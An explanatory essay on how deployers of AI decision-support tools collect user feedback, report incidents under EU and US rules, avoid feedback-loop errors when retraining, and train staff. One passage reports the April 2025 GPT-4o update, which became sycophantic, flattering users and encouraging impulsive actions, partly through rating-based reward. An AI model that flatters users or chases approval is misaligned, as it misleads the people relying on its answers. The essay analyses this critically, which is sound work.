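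So the caseworker's angry message has some value if somebody reads it and looks up the cases. But this method can't find faults that nobody comments on. The alerts in the study followed fixed rules, and a broken rule provokes complaints because it makes the same mistake every time. A model that has learned from data may make scattered mistakes that no single user sees twice, and angry comments are probably less useful for finding those.

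Users say they want to report more. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about tools for reading chest X-rays. The radiologists, who all used such a tool daily, considered a feedback function essential. They were tired of seeing the tool mark nipple shadows and the leads of heart monitors as possible disease, and wanted to flag such errors where they saw them. The AI experts wanted experienced doctors to identify the type of error, its location and its likely cause, rather than just mark an output right or wrong.

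Both groups also insisted that giving feedback take almost no effort, which is hard to combine with the detail the AI experts wanted. One compromise would be a single click for an ordinary mistake and a fuller form for one that keeps recurring. The interviews don't show whether radiologists would use either. All 11 had four years' experience with AI and had agreed to discuss it, and Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong asked for opinions but didn't measure how often anyone sent feedback.

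Serious incidents also go unreported. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider how British hospitals could monitor software that cleared normal X-rays without a radiologist. They expect that reports of harm would not be enough, because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low, though they give no figure. They suggest that radiologists also read a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared. This is an extreme case, since no radiologist would normally see the images. But people who do see a tool's outputs can also miss its decline, as most participants did in the heart-sound experiment.

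If a fault affects 40 cases a month on one ward, and users notice half of them and report one in ten of those, the deployer will receive two reports. A second ward with the same fault but more conscientious staff may send ten. The reports show that the fault exists, but a manager who used them to estimate how common it is would wrongly conclude that it is five times as common on the second ward.

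### Do users owe anyone a report?

One argument for a duty to report is that users can see errors the provider can't. The caseworker knows that the dates of birth don't match, and the provider doesn't. If she says nothing, the tool will go on flagging innocent people, and some will lose money they need. Reporting the error takes her a few minutes. She is in a similar position to a pharmacist who notices that two drugs come in nearly identical boxes. Most people would expect the pharmacist to tell someone, even though pharmacists aren't responsible for packaging.

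Fairness is another reason to report faults. If earlier users' reports kept a tool from misleading someone, she has benefited from their effort and should contribute in turn. This argument covers more cases than the first because it includes minor faults that do no serious harm. But it is weaker because it depends on the earlier reports having led to improvements. Someone who has used a tool for three years without seeing a fault repaired has little obligation to report for this reason.

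One objection to reporting is that users seldom get time for it. The Thai radiologists read about 31 chest X-rays a day. A five-second mark on each would take less than three minutes in total, but two minutes of feedback on each would take an hour. If a hospital made the longer feedback a professional duty without reducing the workload, radiologists would have to work late or patients would wait longer. One of the AI experts objected even to a single extra click, because a doctor who does the task 100 times would have to make 100 extra clicks. Lack of time is a good argument against requiring comments on every output, but it is a weak reason to leave a fault unreported when it has just stopped someone's benefits.

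Another objection to reporting errors is that the company may use doctors' corrections to improve its product, then charge their hospital more for the new version. This objection is convincing when the company wants a radiologist to grade 500 scans, work it would otherwise have to pay for. It is much less convincing when the radiologist has seen the software miss a collapsed lung. The next patient has no influence over the company's prices, and it would be wrong to leave him at risk because the company might profit from the warning. An employer can therefore negotiate payment for routine help with product development, but reports of dangerous errors shouldn't wait for a contract.

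Users can't report faults they don't notice. A doctor who sees 15 outputs a week and learns the outcome of two doesn't breach any duty by missing a slow decline in a tool's accuracy. Employers can still get more information by asking. In the heart-sound experiment, three times as many participants reported the decline when the researchers asked about it directly. Some of the extra participants may have realised only when they heard the question, but a manager would still want their answers. A monthly question such as "Has the tool got worse at anything?" could bring out doubts that users didn't think were worth reporting on a form.

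Requiring a report is hardest to justify when nobody will read it. If a nurse has described the same fault three times without a reply, a fourth report will probably achieve nothing. When the fault could seriously hurt someone, though, the lack of a reply is a reason to take it to the safety team or a regulator. Ten nurses may also see the same fault and each assume that another has reported it. A public list of known faults, where anyone can add a case with one click, would help with both problems because staff could see what others had reported and what had happened since.

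These arguments support a limited duty to report for the individual user. An employer can fairly ask her to report harm or a near miss on the day she learns of it, to report a repeated fault once with a few examples, and to give an honest reason when she overrides an output. It can't fairly ask her to grade outputs routinely in her own time, diagnose the software, or find faults she can't see from her desk.

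The employer has a larger role. It should give staff paid time and a short form for reporting, and keep their reports out of their appraisals, since a doctor who reports that she followed bad advice is also reporting her own mistake. A named person should reply to every report and pass faults on to the provider, which may have received the same complaint from other customers. The employer should also collect outcomes from its own records and check a sample of cases for errors nobody noticed. When it buys the tool, it can require the provider to acknowledge reports, say what it has changed and warn other customers about serious faults, none of which a single caseworker has the power to obtain.

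### What the law requires

The laws below put reporting duties mainly on organisations. Individual users may also have duties under an employment contract, a professional code or national law, so a doctor with no duty under the AI Act may still have to report an incident to her hospital.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system, inform the provider where relevant, and report serious incidents | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
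| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life | On paper, applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to the authorities | On paper, applies since 2 August 2026 |
| US medical-device reporting | Manufacturers, and facilities such as hospitals | Report deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers must also report some malfunctions | In force |
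| US health-record certification | Developers of certified software | Let users send feedback on some kinds of decision support | In force, with changes due at the end of December |

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must also stop using the system. Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for gathering information after the sale, including data that deployers may supply. The two articles are meant to work together, since a provider can't analyse faults that a hospital doesn't report.

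Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, or ten days if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a recruitment tool that systematically ranked women lower could cause a serious incident without injuring anybody. For medical devices that already have their own reporting system, Article 73 covers only these breaches of rights.

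In July 2026 the European Union postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 26, but did not change the start date of Articles 72 and 73. Those two articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. It is therefore doubtful whether any provider has to report an incident under Article 73 yet.

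The postponed rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they take effect, so an employer could keep using an unchanged recruitment tool from 2026 for years without having to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Providers are also waiting for details. The July amendment gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on incident reports. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes it as intended for deployers as well as providers. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident uses terms that are often vague or undefined. For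 example, a benefits agency might reasonably be unsure whether nine days without a payment counts as a serious incident.

In the United States, a hospital must report a death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, both to the FDA and to the manufacturer, within ten working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors can report directly to the FDA, but federal law doesn't require them to. EU law requires manufacturers to report serious incidents. Member states must encourage health professionals to report them too, and national law can make this compulsory.

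These duties cover only software that counts as a device. Under the exemption for decision support, a tool that lists treatment options for a doctor to review may not count. If it doesn't, neither the hospital nor the provider has to file a device report when the tool contributes to a death, and the hospital's own reporting system may be the only place where its role is recorded.

**Health records.** American hospitals need federally certified health-record software to take part in some Medicare programmes. To be certified, the software must let users give electronic feedback on "evidence-based" decision support, according to *Decision support interventions* (2025) from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what staff must be able to export: the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and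 any feedback the user gave. The list leaves out the tool's version, its inputs and the consequence, which the useful report described above would include.

The requirement also leaves out tools that learn from data, such as many sepsis predictors, which the certification rule puts in a separate "predictive" category. It covers only alerts based on guidelines and similar fixed rules. A hospital may therefore have a certified way to collect complaints about follow-up reminders but none for complaints about a model that estimates patients' risk of dying. The rule also doesn't require clinicians to submit feedback or developers to respond to it.

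The federal rule that ends disclosure requirements for predictive tools, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), mostly takes effect in late December. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes a proposal to drop 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the final rule drops 14. The rule also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to their predictive tools. The feedback requirement belongs to the same criterion on decision support, so a hospital that uses the export should check the amended wording before the end of December. To be certain of keeping the function, or of having one for its predictive tools, the hospital can include it in its contract with the software company.

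## Using feedback to improve the tool

A report improves a tool only if somebody finds out what went wrong and changes the right thing. Suppose the caseworker's three claims, with their mismatched dates of birth, reach an agency and a provider that handle such reports well. The report would go through seven steps:

1. Triage. The agency checks the same day whether the fault is still harming anyone. It restores the payment it stopped and tells staff to compare dates of birth before acting on this flag.
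2. Independent review. Another caseworker, who sees the claims without the flags, decides whether each claimant had undeclared earnings.
3. Diagnosis. An engineer reruns the claims with their original inputs and looks for the cause in the data, the model, the interface and the way staff use the tool.
4. Repair. The engineer makes the matching rule compare dates of birth.
5. Testing. The provider runs the new version on the three claims, on past claims that the tool flagged correctly, and on a fresh sample.
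6. Release. One office gets the new version first, and the provider keeps the old one ready in case it has to go back.
7. Answer. The provider tells the caseworker what it found and changed, and warns its other customers. The agency looks up everyone else the old rule flagged.

Testing on correct flags matters because a repair can cause new errors. If an employer mistyped a claimant's date of birth, the new rule will miss her undeclared job. The agency would probably accept a rule that removes 40 wrong flags and loses 2 correct ones, but not one that loses 30. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating all the tests done before the first release whenever a provider refines a model.

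### Repairs that need no retraining

The complaint "the earnings flag is wrong again" could have at least four causes, and retraining the model straight away would probably fix none of them.

| Where the fault is | What the engineer finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Payroll records arrive two months late and show jobs that claimants have left | Fix the data supply, or show the date of each record |
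| Model | The matching rule ignores dates of birth | Change the rule |
| Interface | The screen says "undeclared earnings" when the tool has only found a similar name | Change the wording and show both records |
| Use | Staff stop payments on the strength of a flag, although the instructions tell them to phone first | Give staff time to phone, and block the payment stop until they have |

A deployer can also raise an alert's threshold, send the alert to different staff or switch it off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) summarises a hospital study by Cook and colleagues in which the response to problems included changing the rules that routed images to the tool.

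Retraining makes sense when the model has learned a wrong or outdated pattern. *PRIME 2.0* advises finding the precise cause first, since the model may need only recalibration, an adjustment of its existing parameters. For example, recalibration may be enough if patients with a score of 20% now return to hospital 30% of the time, but the tool still ranks patients correctly by risk. In the United States, the provider of a medical device can describe its planned changes and retraining method in advance, so that it doesn't have to apply for approval of every new version.

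Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) point out that clinical models can get much worse if they aren't updated as patients and their surroundings change, but that updates can introduce new risks. Many of these risks come from the labels used for retraining.

### Why recorded decisions make poor labels

If users saw the tool's output before they decided, their decisions partly repeat it. This makes the decisions less useful as labels, even though there are thousands of them and they take no extra effort to collect.

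A hypothetical tool has the same accuracy as the ward alert discussed earlier, but is for a disease that doctors diagnose by judgement. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. The tool flags 80 of them and 90 healthy patients. Doctors confirm all 80 correct alerts and 27 of the 90 false ones. They find only 10 of the 20 ill patients without an alert. The hospital's records therefore list 117 patients as ill (80 + 27 + 10), and the tool flagged 107 of these.

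| | In reality | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 117 |
| Ill patients with an alert | 80 | 107 |
| Share of ill patients the tool caught | 80% | 91% |
| Share of the 170 alerts that were right | 47% | 63% |

Doctors have made the tool look better than it is by following its wrong suggestions and missing problems it failed to flag. This effect will grow as they over-rely on it more.

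These records could also lead the provider to reject a better tool. A perfect version would flag the 100 ill patients and nobody else. But the records list only 90 of those patients as ill, because doctors missed the other 10, and they wrongly list 27 healthy patients as ill. The perfect version would therefore seem to catch 90 of 117 cases, or 77%, compared with 91% for the old version. A provider that mainly wanted to miss fewer cases would keep the old version.

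Under-reliance distorts the records the other way, because every correct alert that a doctor wrongly dismisses is recorded as a false alarm. Labels that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as a laboratory result or a repaid loan, are more reliable. But someone first has to order the test or approve the loan, and the tool may have influenced that decision.

### Retraining on the tool's own mistakes

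If the provider retrains the tool on these records, the 27 healthy patients become examples of the disease. The new version will be more likely to flag similar patients, some doctors will confirm those alerts, and the next set of records will contain more of these errors. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, call this error amplification. A model may eventually predict its own earlier outputs instead of the disease, while its accuracy against the recorded labels seems stable or even improves.

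The clearest example is from intensive care. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors move him to palliative care, and he dies earlier than he otherwise would have. The records then show the prediction as correct.

Adam and colleagues simulated the process with about 31,000 intensive-care records, updating a model every year to predict death within 48 hours. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death. When the model initially flagged 20% of the patients who would survive, complex neural networks deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model, because they could fit the false labels more closely. At 10%, model complexity made no clear difference.

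Real doctors reject some false alarms, so the worst case exaggerates the danger. In another simulation, the model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, but only half of those errors entered the records. Its performance declined considerably less than that of a model that flagged 10% and had every error recorded, even though both began with about the same number of false labels. Adam and colleagues explain that a stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas the simulated users corrected errors of every kind. When users reject wrong advice, they therefore also keep those errors out of the data used to train the next version.

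Dropping every flagged case before retraining the model was the most effective remedy in the intensive-care simulation. However, for the tool with 170 alerts, this would remove 80 of the 100 ill patients from the new data. Keeping the original training data also helped, because the false labels then made up a smaller share of the total. Automated searches for corrupted labels were much less useful, and on a set of credit records they did no better than chance.

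Hospitals often run a silent trial before launch, in which the tool makes predictions that clinicians don't see. The trial can't reveal error amplification, because the predictions don't affect anyone's decisions.

Overall accuracy can also rise while a bias gets worse. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), researchers repeatedly added images to a classifier's training set, with the classifier itself labelling 50% or 80% of them. Over 90 rounds, the extra data improved its accuracy by 2.4% and 1.6% respectively, but its tendency to label too many images as dogs grew. A hiring tool could similarly become more accurate on average while growing more biased against one group of applicants. A provider should therefore check the tool's predictions for each group separately after an update.

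### Outcomes that nobody can observe

A bank knows which borrowers defaulted but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to a 2017 study of bail decisions by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

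The problem gets worse when the tool's output determines who is accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one kind of applicant, and all of them have the same outcome. If a bank's model approves only homeowners and they all repay, the bank's records will contain only repaid loans to homeowners. However often the bank retrains the model on those records, it won't find out that many tenants would have repaid too.

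*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) shows how much a tool's predictions depend on what its developers assume about missing outcomes. The study used 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania to predict which defendants would fail to appear. Only 0.01% of those denied bail failed to appear, because nearly all of them were in custody. A model trained on these outcomes as recorded will rate the defendants judges considered riskiest as the most likely to appear.

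Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling detained defendants. A developer can assume that all of them would have appeared in court, assume that none would have, leave them out, give extra weight to released defendants who resemble them, or copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants. Each method relies on an assumption that nobody can check. On defendants whose outcomes were known, all the models did about equally badly, scoring between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. But the choice of method sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. A test on released defendants therefore can't show which method is best for detained defendants.

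Experts can estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. Nobody could know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, because doctors had limited their treatment or another fatal problem had intervened. Developers have often labelled such patients as unable to recover, which mostly teaches a model when doctors tend to stop treatment.

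Three to five experts reviewed each of these 1,429 patients and estimated the chance of recovery with continued treatment. Models that ranked the other patients about equally well could give very different estimates for this group. Making Shen and colleagues' model agree more with the experts generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes. The experts' estimates can also be wrong, and collecting several thousand of them takes a lot of specialist time.

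A bank can remedy this more directly by lending to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse. If it makes 50 such loans of £2,000 and 30% of the borrowers default without repaying anything, the experiment costs it £30,000. Courts and intensive-care units have much less freedom to experiment, but researchers can sometimes use existing differences, as Angelova and colleagues did when they compared lenient and strict bail judges.

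### When treatment prevents the predicted event

An alert can look wrong because it led to treatment that prevented the problem it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a tool that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If a doctor responds to the warning by giving fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure never falls, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

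In every 1,000 patients, the ward alert flags 170, including 80 of the 100 who would deteriorate without extra treatment. If the alerts lead doctors to treat these patients, and the treatment prevents half of the 80 deteriorations, the records will show 40 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 20 among the others. Only 24% of alerts will seem right, instead of 47%, and the tool will seem to catch 67% of cases (40 of 60) instead of 80%. A manager might then switch it off even though it was preventing 40 deteriorations in every 1,000 patients.

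If the hospital knew how many events the alerts had prevented, it could correct the figure:

true share of right alerts = observed share + (events prevented ÷ number of alerts)

Here that is 24% plus 40 ÷ 170, or 47%. The 40 is hard to find. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) estimates it from how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it once the tool is in use. In the paper's simulations, this recovered the tool's true accuracy. Without the correction, when the tool raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of cases caught was about 40% too low, and the measured share of alerts that were right was about 65% too low. The method requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, and it works only for yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

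Retraining on such records can damage a good model, because it may learn that patients with these warning signs usually do well. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation in which models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom a tool correctly leaves unflagged. Another tool can also cause this damage. A model that predicted death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after the hospital had been using a model for kidney injury. The provider of the death model may not know that the hospital has the kidney model.

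A study of a tool in real use suggests smaller losses. In October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch, which predicts deterioration on medical wards. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and checked records for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining. Each retraining caused a drop of less than 2% in a standard measure of how well the model ranks patients, but the drops added up. Leaving patients who had triggered an alert but not deteriorated out of the retraining data may reduce the problem.

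The cleanest way to measure a tool that triggers treatment is to see what happens without that treatment. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, consider pausing an established programme, such as phone calls to patients at high risk of returning to hospital, but note that the hospital may have to furlough or reassign the team. A randomised trial keeps the team working and provides an untreated group for comparison, but it is often complex and expensive. Chen and colleagues' method also uses data from the treated group, so a small trial yields more information.

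Withholding alerts at random would also work, but Ansari and colleagues warn that it could put patients at risk once the tool is part of standard care. A hospital can instead compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who have similar risks but get different treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this idea to tools whose model or threshold changes during the study. The method measures whether the tool and the treatment together help patients near the threshold, not how accurate the tool is.

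### Who gives feedback, and what approval means

Ratings and comments come only from people who choose to give them. They leave out users who believed a wrong answer or gave up on the tool, and people affected by its output who never see a feedback button, such as rejected job applicants. A provider that relies on complaints will therefore hear most about errors that are easy to spot. For example, it may correct errors in a patient's sex in letters the tool drafts, but never hear about a plausible wrong dose. Users who see fewer obvious mistakes might then check the letters less carefully.

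Users usually rate an answer before they know whether it was correct, so a positive rating doesn't show that it was. Suppose a doctor consults a language model about 200 patients, and her own first diagnosis is right for 150 of them. She approves 80% of the answers that match her diagnosis and 50% of those that don't. A model that always matches her diagnosis is right 150 times and gets 160 approvals. A model that is always right matches her diagnosis 150 times and differs from it 50 times, so it gets 145 approvals (120 + 25). A provider that chose between them by approval rate would pick the first model, which repeats all 50 of her mistakes.

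Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals score a model's answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

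Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, to reduce the harm quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours and, like the prompt change, required no retraining.

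This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company had made several changes at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A provider of decision-support tools could reasonably use thumbs-down ratings to choose cases for expert review, without treating a thumbs-up as evidence that an answer was right.

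### What better evidence costs

Each of these remedies deals with part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second reading, by an expert who hasn't seen the output | Labels that repeat the tool's answer | Specialist time, and experts can be wrong too |
| Random audit of cases with and without alerts | Errors that nobody reports | Many files to read for each missed case found |
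| Log of what the user saw, when she saw it and what she did next | Separating independent decisions from influenced ones | Storage, privacy, and staff who may feel watched |
| Outcome follow-up | Labels based on opinion instead of events | Delay, missing records, and outcomes that treatment or refusal has changed |
| Held-out data: reliably labelled cases that the provider never uses for training | Comparing versions fairly | The cases go out of date, and lose value if developers keep adjusting the tool to do well on them |

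Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, show how much work good labels take. To test software that reads prostate biopsies, two specialists independently judged 150 slides without seeing its output, then settled their disagreements by discussion. To produce the data used to develop the software, 27 pathologists marked up 2,115 slides, and senior reviewers checked them at two levels. Ordinary unaided readings would have taken less work but been less reliable. The majority view of 11 pathologists missed two of the 109 cancers the specialists identified.

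Random audits can check alerts quickly, but finding missed cases takes much longer. In the worked example, a reviewer could read 50 flagged files at ten minutes each and, in a little over eight hours, estimate the share of correct alerts to within about 14 percentage points. But only 20 of the 830 unflagged patients are ill, so to find ten of them she would have to read about 415 files, which would take about 69 hours. These audits measure the tool's accuracy but not whether users catch its errors, which can be tested by planting known ones.

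Logging costs less than a large audit, and most other remedies depend on it. A simulation study reported by ACP Internist recommends tracking how and when predictions influence decisions. The time at which an output appeared is especially useful to record. If a doctor ordered antibiotics at 9:50 and the sepsis alert appeared at 10:00, the alert couldn't have influenced her decision, so it serves as an independent label that required no extra work. Software that makes users answer before they see the output produces such labels in every case, which is a reason to consider it even where it doesn't improve decisions.

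Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see the tool's output, for a random fraction of patients to avoid disrupting the work. Asking only afterwards is unreliable because the output may already have changed their minds.

Okunola notes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that outcomes may not be readily available for follow-up and that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise for routine monitoring. American and European regulators stress monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline in performance. A deployer with little money should probably start by auditing a few alerts a month and logging outputs, because it can look up many outcomes later but can't reconstruct what was on a user's screen.

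### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must design these systems to prevent possibly biased outputs from shaping the data the system later works from, or to limit this as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The amending text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones this duty to the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as Article 14 on human oversight.

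The wording most clearly fits a tool that updates itself as people use it. Many tools stay fixed between releases, and the provider trains each new version on data that includes users' decisions. Whether such a tool "continues to learn" is debatable, but the risk is the same, since Adam and colleagues' simulations used periodic updates of this kind. The same paragraph requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from their interaction with people, which may cover some of these cases. The paragraph doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider could use blind readings, held-out data or something else.

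### Has user feedback improved tools in practice?

Few studies have measured whether feedback from users made a deployed tool better. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to the end of February 2026 for research on clinical AI after development. They found 18 relevant studies, only some of which monitored tools in live use. Several studies described a response to problems, such as investigating the cause, changing the routing or replacing the model, but El Arab and colleagues found that trials comparing ways of monitoring tools and responding to faults were largely absent. In *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* (2026), Tsitiridis, Perakis and colleagues reviewed 192 sources on coordinated health care and concluded that most deployed systems share data and run analyses but adapt only weakly to what happens afterwards.

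One of the better-documented examples is AI Consult, which Penda Health rebuilt after seeing how clinicians used it. However, the study of the rebuilt version compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from clinicians' feedback.

A provider could measure this without a large research budget. For a month, the benefits agency could use the repaired matching rule in half its offices, chosen at random, and the old rule in the rest. Staff in every office would compare dates of birth by hand so that nobody loses a payment. Caseworkers who can't see the flags would check a random sample of claims from both groups. If the old rule produced 40 wrong flags per 1,000 claims and the repaired rule produced 10, and the repaired rule still caught as many people with undeclared jobs, the agency could credit the caseworker's report with preventing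 30 wrong flags per 1,000 claims.

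## Training users in AI literacy

A reporting form is little use to someone who can't tell when an output is wrong. AI literacy means having the skills and knowledge to use an AI system in an informed way and know its risks. A course can teach it for AI in general or for one tool. This table compares the two kinds of course for a doctor who uses the ward alert discussed earlier. The details are invented.

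| What she needs to know | General lesson | Lesson about the ward alert |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | AI works best on cases like those it learned from | It predicts deterioration in the next day for adults on general wards, and nobody has tested it on pregnant women |
| Typical errors | AI makes mistakes | It goes off after exertion or a mistyped pulse, and misses patients whose main symptom is confusion |
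| Reading the numbers | A probability isn't a certainty | It catches 80% of patients who deteriorate, and 47% of its alerts are right |
| Checking | Verify important outputs | Repeat the readings and examine the patient |
| When to stop | Don't rely on AI blindly | If new readings stop reaching the software, ignore it and go back to manual checks |
| Reporting | Tell someone about problems | Use the button in the patient's record, and phone the safety team if the patient came to harm |

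The provider can supply most of the last column, but the hospital has to work out some of it locally. On a ward where only 50 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, the same software would give 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so 30% of its alerts would be right. A doctor who moved there and still expected 47% of alerts to be right would trust them too much.

General lessons last longer than knowledge of one tool, which goes out of date when the provider updates it, and they carry over to the next tool. They matter more for a language model because nobody can list its typical errors on every question a user might ask. Users therefore have to rely more on habits such as opening the cited source.

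### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 of the EU AI Act applies to every organisation that provides or deploys AI, not only those with high-risk systems. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and anyone else who operates AI for them. In July 2026 the European Union replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development of AI literacy". The measures must take into account what people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. The amended article adds that organisations don't have to guarantee any individual's level of literacy. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

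Recital 8 of the amendment explains the change. Stakeholders had reported that a strict obligation didn't suit every type of organisation, and the old duty created extra compliance work, particularly for smaller enterprises. The recital still calls AI literacy a strategic priority.

The case against the softer wording is that an employer may now comply without anyone learning much. A bank could show all its loan officers the same one-hour video and give them no other training. This would save the bank money, but the harm from a wrongly refused loan would fall on the applicant. Staff at small employers may need the training most, because they may have no colleague who understands the tool.

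The change can be defended because the Act never said what level was "sufficient", and a duty to reach it might have produced certificates instead of skill. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. But that duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest and doesn't cover other tools, so for many users Article 4 is the only training rule in the Act.

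Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, advice from the German regulator, suggests three steps:

1. Identify needs: who works with which AI systems, for what purpose and with what risks.
2. Design measures that fit those people, their experience and the context, with goals and named responsibilities.
3. Keep records, evaluate whether the measures met their goals, and refresh them when the systems or their uses change.

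The regulator recommends starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the organisation's own systems, and finally training people for their particular roles. Employers don't need a certificate or an AI officer, but a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, so the regulator advises them to document what they do. An employer can't tell from a record of who attended and for how long whether anyone learned to use the tool, so it also needs a goal it can observe, such as "repeats the readings before calling intensive care".

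### Good tools and bad advice

Training could help people get more out of a good tool or resist one that is wrong, and trials of these two effects are easy to confuse. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan took a course and then worked through up to six written cases. The course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise AI errors, according to the university LUMS. Physicians who could consult GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2).

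The paper concludes that the result highlights the need for AI education. But both groups had taken the course, so the trial measured the benefit of the model and can't show what the course added. Physicians with the model also scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone, so even after 20 hours of training they didn't use some of its good advice.

Training could explain why this trial found a larger benefit than the American one, in which access to GPT-4 barely helped physicians who had no such course. The physicians' starting points could also explain the difference. Without a model, the Americans scored 74% and the Pakistani physicians 43%, so the Pakistani physicians had far more room to improve.

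The evidence on bad advice has the same gap, because Qazi and colleagues also tested only trained physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, on-screen accuracy cues raised trained physicians' scores further, so their training had left room for improvement.

A four-group trial could show whether training makes physicians more discerning or only more suspicious, by giving trained and untrained physicians either good advice or advice with errors. Suppose untrained physicians score 85% with good advice and 60% with bad advice, and training raises the 60% to 70%. If the 85% stays the same, training has taught physicians to tell good advice from bad. If it falls to 75%, training has only made them more suspicious.

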